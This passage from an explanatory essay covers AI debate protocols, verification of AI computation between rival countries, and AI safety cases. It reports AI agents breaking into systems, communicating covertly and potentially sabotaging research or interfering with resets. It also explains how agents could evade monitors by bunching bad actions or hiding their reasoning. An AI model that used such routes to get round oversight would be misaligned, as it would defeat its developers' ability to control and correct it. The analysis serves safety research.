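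Human judges have done less well in recent studies than in the hidden-story test. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The share of correct judgements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it didn't rise when judges had a single adviser.

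Carro and colleagues see this as support for debate. The result does show that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges chose between only two statements, so 57.6 percent accuracy is not far above guessing. In groups that decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79, though that drop may be due to chance.

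It is also unclear whether people or models make better judges. People did better in the hidden-story test, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that models did better on claims about COVID-19. After debates, AI judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

### False arguments that hide their flaw

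Bob can beat Alice in the prime-counting debate because he can find the false figure. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that she is wrong. To defend her claim, she divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To identify a false claim, Bob would have to find a factor, which is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

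This is an obfuscated argument. Alice has turned an easy question into hard ones, so Bob knows she is lying but can't show where. Such arguments also arose without prompting in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020. They are the most serious theoretical objection to the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw:

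1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that claim down, and they repeat the process.
4. A person judges the claim at the bottom. Alice gains if Bob's figure was off in the direction she named, and a bigger error earns her more.

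Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says the argument as a whole fails and gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice can't identify an estimate that is badly wrong. If she picks a claim that happens to be true, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she tries the same trick at the next level, it is off by only 0.01. Alice therefore no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

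Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can win against any Bob (completeness), and against a dishonest Alice, Bob can hold her average reward down without needing vastly more computing power than she has (soundness). If training reaches a stable outcome in which neither side can do noticeably better, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The number ε depends on how often these assumptions fail:

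- Alice can correctly answer every smaller question in her argument.
- The argument is stable, so that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the whole. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, where ρ is a fixed number.

For instance, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4, so a 1 percent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 percent doubt about the conclusion. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1 percent doubt about each step could overturn it. If Alice has no sufficiently stable argument, she loses even when she is right, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

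Each assumption may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. To guarantee correct answers on 95 percent of questions with a ρ of 4 and three levels, each assumption can fail on only about one question in 25,600. The theorem also treats the person's judgement in step 4 as correct by definition.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

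### Why a person is a weaker verifier

In the sum-check example, a cheat can succeed only if the verifier's random choices happen to favor it. Repeating the check five times with new random numbers cuts the chance of that from about 2 percent to about three in a billion. But repeating a debate five times doesn't help if the judge is impressed by technical language every time.

To test for this kind of error, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote 68 debates about detective stories and gave one side an unfair style, such as extra length, jargon or faulty logic. Among 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. They kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the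 effect of an average bad argument. But training also selects for arguments that sway the judge, and does so over many more attempts.

Several judges could outvote one judge's bias if their biases differed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, results from voting groups of people were encouraging. For AI judges, however, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the best judges mostly made the same mistakes.

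Debate also makes each of the judge's decisions matter more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a suitable debate about a calculation with s elementary steps, or 33 bits for a billion steps. This saves a lot of human time, but if the judge misreads the one disputed point, nothing else in the debate can correct the mistake.

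Most tasks for which people want debate also lack an exact statement, which a task needed to have before a protocol could replace a trusted third party. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that many tasks are subjective or loosely described, so people have to judge the results. Whether 91 is prime has a definite answer, but two careful judges can disagree about whether a summary is fair, even after seeing every relevant fact. A debate can bring out those facts, but it can't provide an exact standard of fairness.

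The judge is therefore a trusted component, and a developer needs evidence that it is reliable. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking before use whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A developer can do this for programs and puzzles because the correct answers are known. For advice or research plans, someone would first have to decide which answers are correct, and the developer would be trusting that person's judgement too.

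## Can rivals check each other's AI computation without a trusted inspector or chip?

Whether a particular model produced a particular text has a definite answer, unlike whether a summary is fair, which careful judges can dispute. Rivals who sign an agreement about AI might therefore be able to use a protocol to check each other.

Suppose two countries, Arden and Brell, agree to run only AI models that have passed certain safety tests. Arden says its data centres comply, and Brell wants proof. Arden won't let Brell's inspectors read its servers, which hold secret model weights and customers' conversations, and it suspects that any device Brell installs will steal secrets. Brell won't accept records from machines that Arden controls. Arden is the prover and Brell is the verifier, though in a real agreement each would be both.

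### Secure hardware and attestation

Many processors can set up a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys the machine's operator never has, detects tampering, and can attest to which software it loaded. Nvidia extends this protection to its AI chips and encrypts the links between them.

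Like the security chip in a laptop, the hardware signs a record of the software that has started, in this case a hash. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains why a distant party might believe the report. The chip's maker burns a secret key into each chip and certifies the keys that the chip derives from it. Brell would send a random number for the chip to sign with the hash, so that Arden couldn't reuse an old report. Brell would then check the signature against the maker's certificate.

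Brell then has to trust the maker. Anyone who holds the maker's keys can sign a report for software that never ran, even without owning a chip. Brell also has to trust the chip's design, and somebody has to read the approved software. The hash must cover every setting that affects what the software does, and Gloria Z thinks missing settings may be the most likely way for such a system to fail.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, Arden could run any model and send Brell a valid report naming an approved model.

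The attack works because the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same memory address always looks the same when encrypted, so an eavesdropper can build up a dictionary of encrypted values. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix would require changes inside the processor. An older design for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write, but Intel dropped it, partly because it was slow. The industry has since moved from small protected areas on PCs to whole protected machines on servers, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

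AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its product is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is reasonable for their usual customers. A hospital that rents servers mainly worries about hackers, other tenants and the cloud company's administrators, who control the software but would have to open the machine to attach a device. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach in its system for running AI agents. The system protects agents from a cloud operator who controls all the surrounding software, but it is not designed to stop physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like.

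Locked cages and cameras can also deter a lone employee, but not Arden's government, which owns the building and employs the guards. Even the protection against software attacks is incomplete. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from one generation of AMD processors using software alone.

Even perfect chips would leave another gap, because a report covers only one protected area, and the same machine can run a second one without Brell knowing. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 AI chips could reach the computing limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days by diverting 1 percent of its capacity.

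### Proving the computation

Arden could instead publish a commitment to its model and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that the committed model produced it. This would remove the chip's maker from the trusted base. Brell would rely on the cryptography, the proof software and the exact statement that Arden proved.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected figures from the developers of several systems. The developers used different hardware and security levels, so the figures show only the rough scale:

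| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one AI chip |
| A whole generated text | GPT-2, 124 million weights | About a third of a second per token |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step |
| A finished model's score on a 512-token text that an auditor chose | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts covered |

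Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast approximate arithmetic. The prover must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which the prover handles one layer at a time.

Estimates of proving time depend heavily on what is being proved. *DiFR* (2025) cites 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a single pass over the finished text can check all the tokens together. Using the 803-second figure, proving that pass would take about 13 minutes.

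The fastest reported proving speed is 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, from a company blog post listed by Xia and colleagues. That is about 20 times faster per token than the 803-second result, on a model more than twice as large. Nobody has peer-reviewed the claim, so it would be unwise to base a treaty on it yet.

Proofs about training are less advanced. The audit in the last row comes from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and it took 8.3 times as long for a model 104 times larger. But the audit shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score. Arden could pass it after training on forbidden data or using more computing power than the treaty allows.

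*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. The prover commits to every value the model calculated, and the verifier checks one randomly chosen path through them. On a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), methods like this can catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but researchers haven't yet shown that they catch a prover who invents the intermediate values, which Brell would have to expect from Arden.

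### Running the computation again

The most direct check is to repeat the computation and compare the results. In refereed delegation, several computers run the same program, and a referee steps in if their results differ. The referee can find the correct result as long as at least one computer is honest. Allen and colleagues describe how it locates the mistake by repeated halving, much as in the prime-counting debate. Each computer has committed to its state after every step, so the referee can compare the states at the halfway point to see which half contains the error. For a program with a million steps, about 20 comparisons narrow the dispute to a single step, which the referee repeats.

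*Verde* (2025) adapts this method to AI, including training. It requires doing all the work at least twice, but the total computation stays below ten times that of running the program once, far less than a zero-knowledge proof needs.

Comparing results exposes cheating only if honest computers produce identical results, and AI chips often don't. They round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from the left, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Different chips split long sums differently, so two honest runs can disagree. Verde's RepOps library sets a fixed order of operations so that different kinds of hardware produce results that match bit for bit.

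Another system, TAO, accepts small differences within limits that its designers measured in advance, which lets chips run at full speed. But a rival such as Arden could use any tolerated difference to smuggle out information, hiding it in digits that nobody checks exactly.

Verde also can't settle the dispute between Arden and Brell by itself, because the referee and the computers that repeat the work all need the model. Arden won't give the model's weights to Brell, and both would have to trust anyone else who received them.

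### Following one request through Cankaya's design

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, proposes repeating the work inside Arden's own building, on machines that check each other. Suppose one of Arden's customers asks a model to translate a contract.

1. **The tap.** The request reaches a group of servers through an optical fibre, and the translation leaves the same way. A network tap, which is a device that copies passing traffic, sees both as part of one long stream of data.
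2. **The hash.** The tap hashes the stream in chunks without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. **The check on the tap.** Brell relies on the tap, so Arden suspects it. A splitter in the fibre gives Arden a copy of everything the tap sends. Arden calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that nothing else went out. Its equipment also receives and re-sends the signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself, and a copy goes back to the tap so that Brell can see that Arden changed nothing.
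4. **The record.** Arden keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. **The challenge.** Later, Brell picks some hashes at random, including the ones for the translation. It sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room in Arden's data centre.
6. **The data.** Arden feeds in the data behind those hashes, along with details such as the software version and how many requests the chip was handling at once. If the data is missing or doesn't match the hashes, Arden has failed the check.
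7. **The re-run.** The room holds at least three small computer systems from different suppliers. Arden trusts one, Brell trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each puts the request back together, runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded translation.
8. **The rules.** Each system checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the request was for a forbidden purpose.
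9. **The disclosure.** The systems compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If all is well, Brell gets back only the hashes it asked about. If not, it may get the hashes of the suspicious data.

This arrangement replaces one chip that both countries trust with a separate system for each. Arden's secrets are safe if Arden's system works, because it would not approve a message that contained them. Brell's system likewise blocks false verdicts. If Arden rigs its system to block an unwelcome verdict, the disagreement between the two systems starts an investigation.

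Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for anyone to verify. Cankaya therefore pairs each one with a small, simple device that the party trusts. The small device gives the powerful chip the inputs but withholds the answer Arden claimed, then compares the chip's result with that answer. Even a corrupted chip can't fake a match without access to the claimed answer, so the small device must also make sure that nobody hides it in the inputs.

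### What both countries still have to trust or inspect

The design does without a trusted chip, but it needs a good deal of inspection. Cankaya calls physical security a prerequisite. The remaining list includes:

- the splitters and one-way links, which both countries inspect. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.
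- the cables, the building's perimeter and everyone who goes in. Guards and cameras watch these all the time, and Arden may insist that inspectors come from several backgrounds and watch one another.
- each country's own small devices, including the factories that made them.
- the premise that the three systems don't share a flaw.
- the premise that no data gets past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such leaks at the servers below a few thousand bits a second, but not to stop them entirely. In the sealed room, where Brell's machines handle Arden's secrets, even a few bits could matter.
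- the software that decides what counts as a forbidden use. This would probably include AI models, and text in the data they read might manipulate them.
- the premise that Arden has no secret data centre, since taps record nothing in a building that Brell doesn't know about.

The two countries also need a procedure for mismatches. A wrong hash could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. If Brell excuses every mismatch, Arden can pass off cheating as a malfunction, and if Brell treats every one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Brell could abuse the process too, by deliberately making its system give a wrong result. This would block a disclosure and so signal one bit of secret information. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

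### Is checking a whole fleet practical?

An obvious objection is that repeating all of Arden's AI work would take a second set of data centres as large as the first. Cankaya's answer is to check random samples. If a fraction *p* of requests break the rules and Brell checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As with the hospital's discharge letters, 3,000 checks are enough for 95 percent confidence about a rate of one in 1,000, regardless of the total number of requests. Arden can't prepare for the checks because it has to commit to the record before it learns which parts Brell will pick.

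Cankaya estimates the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs, which could eventually replace the sealed room. Suppose Arden has 200,000 AI chips that answer 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-weight model. At 803 seconds a proof, 100 of those chips, or 0.05 percent of the fleet, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all those proofs pass, Brell can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. Proofs for a model 100 times larger might take ten times as much computation, though that figure is extrapolated from much smaller models.

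Sampling answers the objection about cost well, but 0.028 percent of 17 billion is still almost 5 million requests a day. If Arden used an approved model for 1,000 forbidden requests a day, perhaps to help design a weapon, Brell's chance of picking one would be about one in 1,600 each day and about 21 percent over a year. The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a violation, which is realistic for an unapproved model but less so for a forbidden purpose that Arden has disguised.

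Cankaya argues that detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. Arden wants to cheat without getting caught, so it will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds what it hopes to gain. A 21 percent chance might deter a country with a lot to lose, but it won't deter one that expects a decisive advantage from those 1,000 requests.

Random samples of the recorded traffic also can't reveal work that produced no traffic. Brell could test for such work by filling a machine's memory with random data and then demanding random pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the machine answers in time, its memory has no room for a hidden program. The test interrupts normal work, and nobody has shown that a device on the network can distinguish the tested server's answers from those of the server beside it.

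### The precedent of nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem when confirming that an object is a real warhead, because the measurements that would show this also reveal secrets about its design. Arms control researchers therefore built "information barriers". Cankaya cites one, CIVET, which analyses radiation readings on simple, fully inspectable hardware with jointly written software and shows inspectors only a yes or no. The sealed room in Arden's data centre follows the same principle.

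According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Tampering can be almost impossible to find. In one experiment, researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any part of the circuit. This history supports Cankaya's decision to stop looking for a shared chip. It also suggests that the rest of the design will take longer than Cankaya's deployment target of "weeks or months".

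AI may be harder to verify than warheads. Gloria Z points out that a dangerous model is a collection of numbers that anyone can copy or send across a border, and that it needs no rare radioactive material. Chips are easier to count, so most proposals focus on them.

### Competing designs

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing narrow-purpose checking devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both countries have verified. Sensitive computations would run there without revealing their contents. The main difference from Cankaya's design is that both countries would have to trust the same facility. That could simplify disputes, because there would be one result instead of three. But each country would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the shared machines, a problem the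 nuclear researchers couldn't solve. Cankaya's design avoids this problem, but needs a carefully guarded room at every site or a secure way to move data to a shared one.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

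*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends combining six largely independent methods. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal a secret data centre that network taps would miss, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical methods until research progresses substantially.

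### What exists and what is only a plan

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Commercial cloud services, including private AI services | Protection from an owner with physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working systems for models with up to 13 billion weights, and a company's claim for 31 billion | Affordable proofs for the largest models and for whole training runs |
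| Exact re-runs | RepOps for the Llama family, and Cankaya's own demonstration on a model with 4 billion weights | Fast re-runs of leading models as companies really use them |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, such as the 60 devices at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A tap that both rivals have attacked and failed to break |
| Sealed room | Nuclear information barriers, and a prototype device that checks a processor's results before releasing them | A room that handles AI workloads |
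| Cankaya's whole system | A working draft | A prototype |

Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism. It leaves some basic questions open, such as how to install the equipment securely, how to power it and where to put the verifier's end of the link. Many of the parts are ordinary products, so engineers could start building and attacking a prototype now.

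## What does a safety case for an AI system assume?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tests, isolation, debates and inspections each address part of the problem, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to use, and convince others. Six industries in Britain use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write them too.

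The developer starts by describing the whole system, including the people and software around the model. It then lists the outcomes it has to prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and argues that each is unlikely enough. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period the case covers. The developer splits each claim into smaller ones until it reaches evidence or something it has to assume. A complete safety case would therefore list its trust assumptions.

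### Four arguments and their premises

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types:

- The system is incapable of the harm (inability). Testers break the harm into smaller tasks, train the model to do them, and find that it still fails. The main premise is that this effort would have drawn out the ability if it existed. The testers must also have thought of routes about as good as those a determined user would find.
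- External measures contain it (control). The testers assume that the model will try its best to get round the monitoring and isolation, so they don't have to trust its intentions. The premise is that they can find the ways round as well as the model can.
- It will behave well (trustworthiness). The premise is that good behaviour in tests continues in use. This is false if the model is only waiting for a better opportunity, or if some rare input that no test included sets off bad behaviour.
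- Credible advisers judge it safe (deference). The advisers are other AI systems, and the premise is that they judge safety at least as reliably as human experts and report their judgement honestly. To show that, the developer needs a trustworthiness argument about the advisers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. It is already hard to argue that models are incapable of cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Moving down the list enlarges the trusted base. The first two arguments don't rely on the model's intentions, the third does, and the fourth also relies on the intentions of the advisers. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

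### A ledger for one published case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes a trustworthiness argument for a hypothetical system. The UK AI Security Institute, where all four authors work, publishes such sketches to find out which evidence is missing. This one suits a ledger of assumptions because it states most of its assumptions and lists "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine the evidence.

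In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent for AI research, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Staff send a question to an offline data centre. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The company has trained the agent through debate, and debates continue while the agent works so that training can correct it if it starts to change. A separate copy of the model debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

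The premises and evidence below come from Buhl and colleagues, except the proof in the third row, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published later. The column on who could check is a judgement about the access each check would need.

| Premise | Evidence | Who could check it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ended where neither debater could do noticeably better by playing differently | Rewards level off. No proof covers realistic training methods | The company, or outsiders with its training records | The theorem about honest answers doesn't apply |
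| The model didn't hold back good moves during training | Only ideas for how to get evidence | Nobody yet | The model may keep dishonest habits that training never corrected |
| Winning a debate requires correct answers | A proof, with conditions | Any mathematician | Training rewards false arguments |
| Human judges have no large systematic errors, and the model that imitates them is accurate | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Outside researchers for the people, the company for the model | Training teaches the agent to exploit the errors |
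| Small doubts about the steps of an argument cause only small doubts about its conclusion | None yet | Researchers, using sample arguments | The system gives no answer, which is safe but useless |
| Training during use keeps the error rate from rising | Checks that the company has set it up correctly | The company, or inspectors with access to its logs | The agent can behave worse than it did in training |
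| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Experts' analysis of possible attacks | Outside experts who know the set-up | A low error rate is no protection |
| Separate runs can't coordinate | The reset between runs | Inspectors on site | Small errors can add up over many runs |

Buhl and colleagues consider the lack of evidence about the second premise a major gap, and they expect reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to achieve. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch, but that better techniques could change this.

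The seventh premise is straightforward, as Buhl and colleagues call it, only if the company can limit the errors in each run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1 percent of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But an agent trying to sabotage research would bunch its bad actions together. It could take none in nine runs and ten in the tenth, and its average would still be 0.1 percent.

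The last premise has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate in 2026, though the sketch concerns a different set-up and its reset might have stopped them. Buhl and colleagues note that agents might interfere with the reset. They also note that an agent might escape from the data centre or send out malicious code, but they leave the arguments against both dangers to others. After July 2026, those would be the first arguments to ask for.

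Outsiders can fully check only the proof, and even a correct proof doesn't show that its conditions hold in a real company. The ledger also shows how far the case is from meeting a threshold like 0.1 percent. Seven of the eight premises matter for safety, and if each had only a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false could still be 0.7 percent. A false premise removes part of the argument that no catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't mean that one will.

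### What the laboratories published in 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic assesses several kinds of catastrophic risk from its systems, combining inability arguments, based on what the systems can do, with control arguments, based on the protections in place. The report is about 100 pages long, and at least one appendix is redacted.

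In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog review of the 186-page August report, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His approval depends on the assumption that Anthropic isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Every outside reader has to make the same assumption, because outsiders can find gaps in the reasoning but can't rerun the company's tests or read its internal logs.

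Outside review could replace some of that trust. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of the company's investors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, though Anthropic still selects them.

OpenAI's statement came on 28 September. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines that followed. Developers should:

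- clean the training data, so that training doesn't reward cheating.
- attack their own isolated environments, using versions of the models still in training, to find the gaps.
- store transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically when something looks dangerous.

These guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. They describe practices more than they state premises. An outsider with access could confirm that a company stores its transcripts safely, but could test "monitor agents live" as a premise only if the company said what share of harmful actions the monitor has to catch.

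Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it said then that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. To its credit, the company was admitting that two of the premises its safety cases need were weak. By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

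Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing safety cases is premature, because companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research tried to supply some. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company should test its specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four that a developer has to be able to make, all about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

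1. Training didn't reward subversion. Outsiders can test this only if they see the training data and rewards.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it. Outsiders can run such tests themselves, but models often recognise a test.
3. No model attempted it while the company's own staff were using it. This takes access to internal records, and the records show only what somebody noticed.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it. Outsiders can test this by experiment, though only for the models they get to use.

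OpenAI agreed on 16 November to let Apollo assess these four claims, and signed up three other assessors for different work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. He welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

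It is also uncertain what the public will learn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

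### Readable reasoning is a premise that can expire

Apollo's fourth claim depends on current models writing out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a second model can read it and may catch a plan before the first model carries it out.

In a 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues from several laboratories called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. On hard problems a model needs the written steps as working memory, so the text has to contain much of the real reasoning. They warned that training that rewards only results might let the writing drift away from readable language. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could teach a model to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Future models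 might also reason in internal numbers instead of words. They urged developers to measure how readable the reasoning is and to consider this when deciding how to train.

One of OpenAI's September guidelines, which follows from the second warning, is to keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training can't reward the model for hiding things there.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says that the company's models had become "increasingly difficult to monitor" as they grew more capable. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell how fast this is happening. The trend is bad for safety cases because developers most need monitoring for their most capable models, where it works least well. A safety case that relied on readable reasoning in 2025 can't simply be reused for the next model.

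Losing readable reasoning would also be a common-cause failure, since it would weaken several claims at once. If a company can no longer follow its models' reasoning, it has less reason to believe that its records contain every attempt at subversion, so Apollo's third claim weakens along with the fourth. Test results also become harder to interpret, because evaluators often learn from the reasoning whether a model recognised the test. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet doesn't depend on readable reasoning, and neither does the debate sketch, in which judges assess the arguments the debaters present. Both are therefore worth having alongside a monitor.

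A developer can still use the premise if the safety case says when it will be rechecked and what result would invalidate it. For example (with invented numbers), the entry might state that a monitor caught 95 percent of planted misbehaviour in one named model, that staff will repeat the measurement after each stage of training, and that they will stop work if the figure falls below 90 percent. Clymer and colleagues similarly want auditors to keep checking whether a case still holds and to withdraw approval when it doesn't. OpenAI reports that it evaluates monitorability during training and before release. That is good practice, but someone also has to set the level at which work stops.

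OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability thresholds. To pass the first, a company would have to show that it can monitor its models. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges two problems with this measure: its values are hard to compare between laboratories, and they don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal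 code.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

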